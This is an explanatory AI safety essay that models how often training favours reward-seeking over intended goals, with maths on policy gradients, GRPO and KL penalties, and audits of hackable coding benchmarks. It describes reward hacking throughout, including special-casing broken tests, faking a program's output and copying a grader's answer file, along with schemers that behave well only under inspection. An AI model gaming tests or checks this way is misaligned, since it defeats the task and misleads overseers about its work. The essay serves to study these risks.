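# How strongly training favours reward-seeking when it rarely conflicts with the intended goal

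## What are the competing motives, and when can training tell them apart?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. AI companies use it to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into assistants and programmers. The score, or reward, stands in for what the developers want, and it is sometimes wrong. A model may therefore learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever scores well. On most training tasks an observer could not tell which, because both lead to the same behaviour. Since 2022 AI safety researchers have argued about how strongly training favours seeking a high score, and the hard case is when the score rarely conflicts with what the developers want.

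An episode is one attempt at a training task. The model gets a prompt, produces a response (for a coding model, often a long run of edits and commands) and receives a reward, usually a single number at the end. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, counts actions as part of the same episode if they share a reward. A model that writes a program for one score and then reviews its own work for another has gone through two episodes, even if both are in one transcript.

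After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix how it responds. For language models the usual algorithms are policy-gradient methods, "policy" being the field's word for a model's way of choosing what to do. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces them to one basic shape, which looks like this for a single prompt and response:

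$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\theta$ the parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient term on the right makes the response more likely. $R(x,y)$ is the reward, and $b(x)$ is a baseline, roughly the model's usual reward on that prompt. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Training makes a response more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

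Many methods estimate the baseline by having the model attempt the same task several times and averaging the rewards. Xu and Ding (2025) point out in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* that if every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The formula also has no term for why the model responded as it did, so the update strengthens whatever computation produced a high-scoring response, whether it was about the user's needs or about the grader.

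### Motives as summaries of behaviour

The intended motive is to do what the developers want, whether or not doing so scores highly. A reward-seeker chooses actions because it expects them to score highly in the current episode. Both terms come from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), which also defines a wider class, fitness-seekers. A fitness-seeker pursues its own selection by training, or a close cause of that selection, such as reward or the reinforcement of each single action. It might also aim at deployment, meaning that developers put the model to work and it keeps its influence there.

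"Motive" here describes a pattern in a model's behaviour. For Mallen and Shlegeris, a model has a motive for X if it tends to pick actions that it believes will lead to X. They do not claim that either the motive or the belief can be located in a specific part of the network. They also concede that the definition fits any behaviour, since one can always say that a model wanted to output whatever it output. Attributing a motive to a model is therefore useful only when the description is short and predicts what the model will do on tasks it has not seen.

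### One broken task in a hundred

Suppose a company trains a coding model on many programming tasks. Each comes with a written specification and a few automated tests that the model can read. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. One task in a hundred has an incorrect test.

Suppose a task asks for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. A correct function returns false for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the tests are sound, a model with the intended motive writes a correct function because the developers asked for one. A reward-seeker writes one because it will pass the tests, and a model that wants to be deployed writes one because good scores help it get deployed. Any of them may make a mistake and earn 0, but their motives don't make any of them more error-prone than the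 others.

Now suppose the test writer forgot the rule about centuries, and one test expects "true" for 1900. A model with the intended motive still writes the correct function, perhaps noting that the test is mistaken, and earns 0. The reward-seeker adds a line that returns "true" for 1900 and earns 1. We call this a divergent episode because the two motives lead to different actions with different rewards. The divergence rate, $d$, is the share of training episodes that are divergent, here 0.01. The reward gap, $g$, is the extra reward that reward-seeking earns in a divergent episode, here 1.

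If six of eight attempts at the sound task succeed, the baseline is 6/8, so each success has an advantage of 1/4 and each failure −3/4. The update makes the model better at programming, but on average it favours neither motive, because attempts that came from reward-seeking succeed no more often than the rest. If one of eight attempts at the broken task special-cases 1900, the baseline is 1/8, so the special case has an advantage of 7/8 and each of the seven honest attempts has −1/8. This update makes the special case more likely and the honest function less likely.

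But if all eight attempts are honest, they all score 0 and the task doesn't change the model. A broken task favours reward-seeking only when the model already sometimes pursues the score. The model's starting propensity, $p$, is how often it does so before this training begins.

In real training, the divergence rate depends on what the model can see and do, as well as on how many tests are wrong. If the model in the example could neither read the tests nor guess what was in them, it would fail the broken task with either motive, so the task would not tell the motives apart. Even a task with perfect tests can tell them apart if the model cannot solve it but can edit the test file.

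The broken task can distinguish a model with the intended motive from one that earns the point, but it can't show why a model earns the point. The model might care about passing tests and have no notion of reward, or it might have learned a habit of copying the expected value whenever the test and specification disagree. Redwood Research counts such rote habits as reward hacking (earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) but not as fitness-seeking, because it considers them less ambitious and probably less dangerous. A model could perhaps learn such a habit from the rare conflict and otherwise stay the same.

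The broken task also doesn't distinguish one fitness-seeker from another. When a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, a model that seeks the reinforcement of each action behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the whole episode. Developers would need a different experiment to find a model that seeks deployment. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", developers make the model a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while a model that wants to be deployed declines so that it stays undetected.

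### The selection argument

The worry about that one task in a hundred rests on an argument about selection. Mallen and Shlegeris treat a network as a collection of computations that push its behaviour in different directions. A computation has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it, and reinforcement learning increases the influence of computations that led to rewarded actions. To predict whether a motive will gain influence, one asks whether acting on it leads to reward or anything else that would strengthen it.

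They apply this to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a rating from a reward model, a second network that grades the output. In the simplest version, reward is the only route from the agent's actions to its later influence, so no motive can do better than competent reward-seeking. A motive to pass only the correct tests does worse, because the agent would earn more reward by also passing the erroneous tests and pleasing the grader. In their terms, the intended motive is less than maximally fit whenever the reward is flawed.

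One episode in which the two motives diverge is enough to rank the intended motive below reward-seeking. The ranking doesn't show how far apart they are, so a motive that loses one point in a hundred ranks the same as one that loses fifty.

Mallen and Shlegeris do not conclude that training will produce reward-seekers. In their simple model, two alternatives can be just as fit: a schemer, which seeks reward as a means to long-term power, and a well-chosen patchwork of smaller drives. Their account also includes what they call an implicit prior, which covers everything apart from selection that makes some motives likelier than others, such as the human text the AI learned to imitate, a bias towards simple solutions, and the prominence developers give to their own intentions. They compare the combination of prior and selection to Bayesian inference, in which evidence shifts a starting belief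 without erasing it, so the motive that selection favours most need not be the one that emerges.

They offer two reasons why the intended motive's shortfall may matter little. First, a weaker set of unintended drives might earn the reward that the intended motive misses. In the leap-year case, that would be an inclination to satisfy wrong tests that has no effect on the other ninety-nine tasks. Second, training stops well short of the optimum. They think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning some of the hacks that the reward would have favoured, because the models never tried them.

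If the model has helper drives, it will still cheat on broken tests, so the idea is reassuring only if the cheating stays there. The argument that training is unfinished applies only until training ends, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of imitated human text to weaken as developers apply more reinforcement learning. They also describe a case in which their theoretical model would be of little use. If early penalties teach an AI to avoid a certain hack, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward, and the outcome then depends more on the order of events than on which motive is fittest.

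Developers can try to close the gap between instructions and reward by fixing the reward so that it reinforces what they want, or by changing the training instructions to ask for something closer to what is rewarded. If the prompt for the leap-year task had said to make the tests pass no matter what, special-casing 1900 would have followed the instructions, and the episode would not have been divergent.

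### Where the dispute came from

Mallen and Shlegeris describe their essay as mostly a repackaging of older ideas, which conflict with each other. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against the common assumption that an agent trained on reward will want reward. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those need not be about reward. A robot rewarded for picking up trash learns something like "if there is trash in view, grab it", and it can become very good at the job without ever representing its reward.

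The same year Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that training on flawed feedback pushes a capable model towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to its raters and disregarding their intent where the two conflict. Human raters make systematic mistakes, and a model that understands its raters will notice when it can get more reward by exploiting those mistakes. In one of Cotra's examples, an AI trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have got more reward by hiding its knowledge that the Earth goes round the Sun. Straightforward honesty can score as well as playing the game only if training contains none of these opportunities, and with even "a few such situations" the best overall strategy is to play the game and watch for them.

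Turner and Cotra disagree less than they seem to. Turner shows that training on reward does not automatically produce reward-seeking, but there are two reasons not to conclude that reward-seeking is unlikely. First, the trash robot has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has read a great deal about tests, graders and machine learning before its first episode. Second, in divergent episodes, grabbing trash and earning reward require different actions. Cotra identifies the strategy with the highest score and assumes that training is thorough enough to find it. Cotra calls it "dangerous and brittle" to bet otherwise, which may be sound advice for a developer but is not an estimate of how strongly a few divergent episodes favour reward-seeking.

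Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, drew a distinction that both sides could use between three kinds of model: those that value reward on the episode for its own sake ("reward-on-the-episode seekers"), schemers, and those that pursue the thing being rewarded without caring about the reward process. Carlsmith agrees with Turner that the structure of training does not settle which kind will result, but thinks it natural to take reward-seeking seriously because it does earn high reward.

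Carlsmith uses the term "slack" for how lightly a training process penalises a motive that loses some reward. A process with little slack is like a finance firm that dismisses anyone whose profits dip. When there is a lot of slack, a motive can easily survive training even if it makes the model forgo one reward in a hundred. Carlsmith suspects that reinforcement learning currently leaves more slack than the text-prediction stage before it, and that developers could reduce this slack by training longer and on more data.

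Low slack alone, however, is not enough to distinguish motives. Suppose training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects it ever meets. An agent that wants gold coins and an agent that wants anything gold will earn the same reward, no matter how intense the training is. Only an episode where another gold object, such as a gold cupcake, is easier to reach than a coin can separate them. The sound programming tasks are like the episodes with only coins, so repeating them, even a million times, does not help distinguish a reward-seeker from an agent with the intended goal.

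This debate tends to mix three questions. The first is how fast reward-seeking gains on the intended motive for a given $d$, $g$ and $p$, which is largely arithmetic. The second, which is harder, is what the pressure changes inside the model. Rewarding the model for special-casing 1900 might teach it a memorized answer to that one task, a rule about broken tests, or a motive to seek a high score in every task. It might also leave the motive alone and change a belief. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that the model could come to think the developers wanted hard-coded answers, in which case it should stop once they convince it otherwise. The third question is how the amount of training affects both the strength of the pressure and what it changes. A push too weak to matter over a thousand episodes may be decisive over ten million, and a longer run may also introduce new kinds of task that an old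 rule does not fit.

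## How strong is the pressure when the motives differ in one episode in a hundred?

The pressure is easy to calculate in a deliberately simplified case. Suppose that in every episode an AI acts either from reward-seeking or from the intended motive, and that the chance of reward-seeking is the same whatever the task. Training can raise or lower this chance, but it cannot produce an AI that seeks reward only on broken tasks. No real network works like this, but the simplification shows how strongly the rare episodes in which the motives diverge affect a motive that also has to operate in all the others.

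### The break-even cost

In a divergent episode, reward-seeking earns $g$ more than the intended motive. In an ordinary episode it may earn slightly less, and $c$ stands for that average shortfall. Over the whole mix of episodes, the average advantage of reward-seeking over the intended motive is

$$A = dg-(1-d)c$$

With one broken task in a hundred and a full point at stake, $dg$ is 0.01. Setting $A$ to zero gives the cost at which the two motives do equally well:

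$$c^{*}=\frac{dg}{1-d}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 0.0101$$

If reward-seeking lowers the AI's score by about a hundredth of a point per ordinary episode, the drop cancels the pressure towards reward-seeking. With a larger drop, training moves the AI away from reward-seeking, and a longer run moves it further away. If half of all tasks were broken, the drop would have to be a full point per ordinary episode to cancel the pressure, so a reward-seeker could fail every ordinary task without falling behind.

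*Physics of RL*, an essay on when training should produce reward-seeking, treats reward-seeking as always fit under conditions given in a footnote. The AI must be intelligent enough and able to infer what the reward depends on, and training must not penalise slowness, for example by deducting reward for long reasoning. If any of these conditions fails, reward-seeking could have the disadvantage $c$.

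If developers subtract 0.01 from the reward for every thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), an AI that spends a thousand tokens per task reasoning about how the grader works loses as much reward over a hundred tasks as it gains from one extra success on the broken task. Wrong guesses about the grader have the same effect if they cause one extra failure in the 99 ordinary tasks.

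A skilled reward-seeker might avoid most of this. Mallen and Shlegeris note in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that pressure for speed may favour quick, context-specific habits over explicit reasoning about selection, but fitness-seekers could use such habits too. An AI could write the obvious program and think about the grader only when a test contradicts the specification. It would then do almost no extra reasoning on ordinary tasks, but it would also be hard to tell apart from an AI with a narrow rule about contradictory tests.

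Reward-seeking could also improve performance on ordinary tasks, because thinking about what a grader will check is a decent way to catch one's own mistakes. If it adds a hundredth of a point on those tasks, they contribute as much to the pressure as the broken ones do. A reader of *Physics of RL* who wanted an explicit term for the overhead of reward-seeking argued that it may be a more efficient way to perform well than many separate skills if it carries over well to new tasks, but that it adds overhead if it depends on those skills anyway. So when the motives diverge in 1% of episodes, even the direction of the pressure depends on small effects in the episodes where they seem to agree.

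Population genetics offers a close parallel, because natural selection acts on a gene only when organisms express it. Barker, Demuth and Wade (2005), in *Maternal Expression Relaxes Constraint on Innovation of the Anterior Determinant, bicoid*, start from the prediction that selection is half as effective on a gene that only one sex expresses, which should leave it with twice the usual variation. In two species of fruit fly, they found at least that much extra variation in the coding part of a gene that only mothers express, compared with a related gene that embryos express themselves. Rarer use should weaken selection further. A social amoeba lives as single cells for many generations between brief gatherings. In *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues (2019) found unusually high variation across 67 strains in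 the genes it uses only when it gathers. They attribute this to generations of inactivity, which weaken selection and leave more to chance. In training, if an AI succeeds on half its ordinary tasks, luck in those tasks outweighs an advantage of 0.01 per episode until it has made roughly 2,500 reward-seeking attempts. The parallel fails in one respect, because an unused gene usually does little harm, whereas a motive shared by all episodes also operates in the ordinary ones and can lose reward there.

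### How long until reward-seeking is as common as the intended motive?

Suppose now that $c=0$, so that only divergent episodes matter on average, and that the AI starts out seeking reward in one episode in a thousand. Let $p(t)$ be its propensity to seek reward after $t$ updates, with $p(0)=p=0.001$. The log-odds, $\ell=\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}$, start at about −6.9 and reach 0 when the two motives are equally common. The strength of the pressure depends heavily on how an update affects rare behaviour.

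Under one rule, the log-odds rise in direct proportion to the advantage:

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=\eta dg \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad T=\frac{\ln(999)}{\eta dg}\approx\frac{6.9}{\eta dg}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Biologists call this rule the replicator equation, in which a type spreads at a rate set by how far its fitness exceeds the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the natural policy gradient method produces the same behaviour when it acts on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

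Plain gradient ascent is slower. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies and work out how training changes the weights. Each policy's logit moves at a rate equal to its current share multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. A policy with a tiny share therefore learns at a tiny rate, however good it is. If a single logit controls the choice between two motives,

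$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=\eta dg\,p(t)\big(1-p(t)\big)$$

and the time to even odds is

$$T=\frac{1}{\eta dg}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}-\frac{p}{1-p}+2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right]\approx\frac{1{,}013}{\eta dg}$$

Nearly all of the 1,013 comes from the first term, 999, which reflects the long period when the behaviour is rare. If each motive has its own logit, one logit rises as the other falls, which halves the time to about 506.

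The gap comes from sampling. If an AI seeks reward in one attempt in a thousand, training has a chance to reinforce reward-seeking only in that attempt. The replicator-style rule compensates by making a proportionally larger update when a rare attempt occurs. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that this correction cancels out of the plain update, and that keeping it makes individual updates noisier.

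| Starting propensity | Log-odds rise with advantage | Plain gradient ascent, one logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10,017 |

The table gives the time to even odds in multiples of $1/(\eta dg)$. In the middle column, the starting propensity makes little difference. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start adds 2.3 to the figure, while making divergent episodes ten times rarer multiplies the whole time by ten. In the right-hand column, changing either by the same factor has about the same effect, but the starting propensity has much more room to vary. An AI that starts with reward-seeking in one episode in ten instead of one in a thousand reaches even odds 76 times sooner, whereas raising the share of broken tasks from 1% to 50% would speed it up only 50 times. So under plain gradient ascent the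 starting propensity can matter more than the divergence rate, and a developer who knows how many tasks are broken would also need to know the starting propensity to predict the outcome.

When $c$ is zero, the total push depends on the number of divergent episodes, so ten million episodes at a divergence rate of 0.1% produce the same total push as one million at 1%. This no longer holds when $c$ is positive, because lowering the rate can then reverse the direction of the push.

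Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning shifts weight between whole policies. They first trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on A alone. The model went from choosing each character about half the time to choosing Alice practically always, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although nothing in the second stage had punished answers to B. Training can evidently strengthen a motive as a whole, including the behaviour it produces on tasks where that behaviour was never rewarded. But the researchers had deliberately trained the model to have both policies at equal strength, and Alice did better on every task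 in the second stage. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training selects between policies, but not the claim that one conflict in a hundred is enough to drive that selection.

Their mathematics also favours the intended motive in another way. If two policies earn equally high rewards and a third does worse, plain gradient ascent increases the ratio of the initially more common good policy to the other. Ordinary tasks therefore favour the intended motive if it starts out more common than reward-seeking. Suppose half of an AI's attempts are incompetent, almost all the rest come from the intended motive, and one in a thousand comes from reward-seeking. By the time training on sound tasks has cut the incompetent attempts to 1%, reward-seeking falls to about one in 5,000 under these equations. Adding one broken task in a hundred hardly changes that figure. The replicator-style rule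 leaves the ratio between equally good policies unchanged.

### Rewards scored within a group

Much current training of language models uses neither rule in its pure form. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, for its mathematics model, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, and it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary:

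$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar R$ is the baseline and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. As before, a group with equal rewards gives no signal.

Suppose the AI makes 16 attempts at the leap-year task, and the one that special-cases 1900 gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the special case gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each honest attempt gets about −0.26. Without the division, the special case would get 0.94. In a group split evenly between success and failure, the division only doubles the advantages, from ±0.5 to ±1. GRPO therefore reinforces a lone success unusually strongly.

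But a broken task can reinforce reward-seeking only if at least one attempt in the group seeks reward. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one is $1-0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%. Since only one task in a hundred is broken, a broken task reinforces reward-seeking in roughly one group in 6,300, or about once every 100,000 attempts. Larger groups raise the 1.6%, to 6.2% with 64 attempts.

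The two effects can be combined. For rewards of 0 or 1, the average push that a divergent group gives to the log-odds equals the standard deviation of its rewards. With this push, raising the propensity from 0.001 to one half takes about $270/(\eta d)$ with groups of 16 and about $63/(\eta d)$ with very large groups. When a full point is at stake, training with groups of 16 takes a little over a quarter as long as plain gradient ascent, which needs $1{,}013/(\eta d)$, but about 39 times as long as the replicator-style rule, which needs $6.9/(\eta d)$.

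The reward gap doesn't appear in these expressions because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If nothing else varies within the group, a broken test worth a tenth of a point creates as much pressure as one worth a full point. Normalisation therefore partly cancels the effect of giving unreliable tests a low weight to limit the damage.

Some developers leave the division out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2025 proposal to remove it because it gives extra weight to questions where correctness varies little. The textbook also notes that without the division, the AI learns less from questions it nearly always gets wrong, where an occasional success may be especially informative. The algorithm cannot boost these rare successes without also boosting equally rare exploits, because a broken test that one attempt in 16 exploits produces the same reward statistics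 as a hard problem that one attempt in 16 solves.

### A penalty for drifting

Developers often penalise the AI for moving away from the model that training began with. They usually measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. A coefficient, $\beta$, sets how much reward the AI loses per unit of divergence.

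*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof of where training ends up if it runs to completion under this penalty:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The final probability of a response is its starting probability $\pi_0$, scaled up exponentially by its reward. Training can shift the log-odds between any two responses by at most their difference in reward divided by $\beta$.

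For a motive shared by all episodes, the relevant difference is the average, $dg$. With $\beta=0.05$, the log-odds can rise by at most $dg/\beta=0.2$, which takes reward-seeking from 1.00 to about 1.22 attempts in a thousand. For a response that the AI gives only when it recognises a broken test, the relevant difference is the full $g$, so under the same penalty the log-odds can rise by as much as $g/\beta=20$. That increase would multiply the odds by about 485 million, making even a response that started at one in a million nearly certain.

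*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes how training approaches the cap. A penalty on the split between two classes of response pulls the log-odds back towards their starting value at a rate of $\beta$ times the distance they have moved. This pull balances a steady push of $dg$ at a distance of $dg/\beta$, the same 0.2. Reward-seeking would rise from one in a thousand to even odds only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0015, or if about 35% of episodes were divergent.

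This limit on a general change of motive is reassuring only if the motive shows in what the AI writes, because the penalty compares probabilities of text. If a reward-seeker and an AI with the intended motive write the same words on every ordinary task, the shift between them adds nothing to the measured divergence there. The penalty then applies only in the divergent episodes, and the cap for the general motive rises from $dg/\beta$ to $g/\beta$. The lower cap still applies if the AI spells out its reward-seeking in its reasoning on every task.

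Within a single response, GRPO's penalty favours small changes for a similar reason. The penalty adds up over tokens, so altering a short final answer adds less to it than altering the whole chain of reasoning before it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this argument about a different failure, in which a model earns reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts, but the argument applies here too. Adding one line that returns "true" for 1900 changes perhaps a dozen tokens, whereas a new habit of reasoning about graders changes hundreds and is penalised on every task where it appears.

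Some developers don't use the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, omits it from its training objective. Without this cap, even weak pressure can shift the motives further for as long as training continues. The cap also becomes less effective if developers periodically reset the reference point to the current model. Each reset permits another shift of 0.2, and about 35 such shifts would bring a motive from one in a thousand to even odds.

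### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculations assume that the AI's skill at acting on each motive stays fixed. In practice, an AI that reasons about its grader will get better at it, so a disadvantage that cancels the pressure early in a run may have vanished by the end. *Physics of RL* lets such skills improve in a toy model with many environments. Like the calculations here, it classifies every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, although an AI can consider both the user's needs and the tests in a single chain of reasoning.

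Selection between models also depends on more than reward. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that companies test their models before release and change the training when they dislike the results. A developer who finds that a model special-cases tests may repair the tasks, which lowers $d$, or discard the model. Strict reward-seeking is then no longer the fittest motive, because the developer's testing can expose it. The same checks could favour a motive that produces good behaviour only under inspection.

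In a later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes what may be a larger gap, which is that selection by reward doesn't account for how an AI's motives change when it reflects on them. Mallen thinks reflection and deliberation might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. An AI that notices itself special-casing tests could decide that it is the kind of system that does so, or it could resolve to stop. The expression $dg-(1-d)c$ includes neither response.

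However, these results depend most on the assumption that a single propensity governs behaviour on both broken and sound tasks. Let $s$ be the fraction of the pressure from a broken task that carries over to the AI's behaviour on sound ones. The calculations for a shared motive set $s$ to 1, while a response confined to broken tasks has an $s$ of 0. For values in between, the pressure on the general motive is about $sdg$. If a tenth of the pressure carries over, a disadvantage of only 0.001 per ordinary episode is enough to cancel it.

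## How often, and in what pattern, does reward depart from what developers want?

Researchers who audit real coding tasks find exploitable flaws in far more than one in a hundred, the figure used earlier as an illustration. But a flaw can change a model's motives only if the model finds it and scores better by using it, which happens less often.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing AI models. An AI carries out these tasks by typing commands, for example to configure a server. The researchers told three leading models to pass each task's automatic check without doing the work. The models could not read the check's code. Another language model then judged whether each pass was a hack or an honest solution. It identified hacks for 323 tasks (16%), and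 the researchers found no false alarms when they examined 49 of these by hand. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and one hack replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a stricter standard for hacks. Each task asks for a fix to a bug in real software and comes with a reference fix. A model wrote patches intended to pass the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan ran those that passed to compare their behaviour with the reference fix's. In 11 of 49 tasks (22%) from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, at least one passing patch behaved differently. The audit's first version, from June 2026, reported 14 tasks, but in three of them the only passing patches amounted to the correct fix.

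The attacker in that count was Claude Sonnet 4. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28 or 29 of the same 49 tasks in each of three runs. Both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see, and without them Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 58% to 32%. The 58% also includes differences in behaviour that may not be wrong, and it falls to 22% if one counts only differences on cases that the bug report describes. So a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and it will probably rise as models improve. On R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, Sonnet 4 could hack between two and four of 16 usable tasks, but that sample is too small to estimate a rate precisely.

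These attackers had been told to cheat. To see what tests reward in practice, Rajan examined 873 patches from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. The developers had kept only patches that passed the tests. About 19% behaved differently from the reference on a case in the bug report, but many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One of these checked for the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. The same procedure found wrong fixes in 5.4% of patches from R2E-Gym's training data and in 2.3% of a newer set from NVIDIA. Models made all these judgements, and the first two sets served as examples to imitate, so the figures are only weak evidence about live reinforcement learning. They do suggest that tests reward wrong work much less often than a determined attacker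 could make them do so.

### When does a flawed test put pressure on motives?

These audits looked for tests that accept a wrong program, unlike the broken leap-year test, which rejects a correct one. A correct program normally passes a lenient test too, so if a model with the intended motive can solve the task, it gets the same reward as a model that cheats, and the episode is not divergent.

Suppose that a share $q$ of tasks is exploitable and that an honest attempt at one of them succeeds with probability $h$. A reward-seeker finds the exploit with probability $f$ and otherwise works honestly. The average gain from reward-seeking, which was $dg$ in the earlier arithmetic, is then

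$$dg = q\,f\,(1-h)$$

When 16% of tasks are exploitable, a model that finds one exploit in ten and can honestly solve 80% of the tasks gains 0.0032 per episode from exploits, about a third of the 0.01 in the leap-year example. A model that finds half the exploits and can honestly solve only 20% of the tasks gains 0.064, more than six times the amount in the example. The pressure to exploit is therefore greatest on tasks too hard for the model to solve honestly.

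Some tests also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found such tests in at least 59% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. An honest model can lose the full point on these tasks, but a reward-seeker gains only if it can work out what the tests require.

Models also differ in how often they use exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 tasks that had both an honest solution and a shortcut, without mentioning cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one in 13.9% of runs. Models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. But a shortcut doesn't always earn more reward than honest work. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps, where honest work would have taken about eight. The answers were correct, so an honest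 run could have scored the same, and only a penalty on time or effort would have favoured copying.

A lenient test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors do not average out over training as random scoring mistakes do, and one might expect the model to drift towards such programs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this directly by using reinforcement learning to train a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with a separate set of about a hundred per task.

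The share of rewards that went to programs the larger test set would reject was already at its long-run level when training began. It did not grow over 400 training steps, or when training ran for twice as long. Models trained on the lenient tests ended only 0.2 percentage points behind on new tasks. Zhang confirmed that about half of the wrongly accepted programs contained real bugs, but these looked like honest mistakes, and the models had made the same ones before training. Two other small models gave similar results. The most likely explanation is that correct programs earned the same point, so the reward did not favour wrong ones. The result may not carry over to larger models that can deliberately look for flaws in the tests, or to tasks that models can't solve honestly.

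### Small steady gaps and rare large ones

Audits like these count outright failures, so they cannot detect a reward that is slightly off on every task. Commenters on Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, debated this kind of departure. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Turner added in 2023 that the argument concerns policy-gradient methods where the agent does not plan with a learned world model.

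A reader sympathetic to Turner suggested that an agent might come to want finished tasks early in training, when finishing them nearly always brings reward, and might then avoid the cases where something else brings more reward. A sceptic found this plausible if those cases were rare and extreme, such as an AI seizing control of its own reward, but much less plausible if small departures occurred throughout training. For example, an AI trained on human ratings might almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like best.

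The sympathetic reader agreed, "other things equal", but pointed out that they may not be equal. Regularization, meaning pressures in training that favour some solutions regardless of reward, could lead training to produce a motive that consistently earns a little less reward.

The earlier arithmetic supports this reply. A penalty for drifting caps the effect of a steady gap of 0.01, and an equal disadvantage elsewhere cancels it. But some developers leave the penalty out, as Zhang did. Without it or some other disadvantage, the effect of a steady gap keeps accumulating, and the sceptic is right that the agent can't avoid it.

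### The same average from two patterns

A gap of 0.01 in every episode and a gap of 1 in one episode in a hundred both average 0.01, but they would probably train a model differently.

Noise makes the steady gap hard to detect. If the model succeeds on half its tasks, a reward-seeker succeeds 51% of the time instead of 50%, and no single episode reveals the difference. The rare gap is about as hard to detect for a motive that operates in every episode, because luck on the other ninety-nine tasks swamps the one clear signal. But noise hardly affects a response that the model gives only on the broken task, because cheating earns 1, honesty earns 0, and the algorithm can compare them on that same task.

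The effect of the rare gap depends more on what the model happens to try. Suppose the model seeks reward in 100 of 100,000 attempts. With the steady gap, those 100 attempts earn an extra 0.01 each on average, for a total of 1. With the rare gap, the expected total is also 1, but all of it comes from attempts at the 1% of tasks that are broken, and there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of the 100 attempts is at a broken task. By luck, one run could therefore reinforce reward-seeking while another with identical settings never does.

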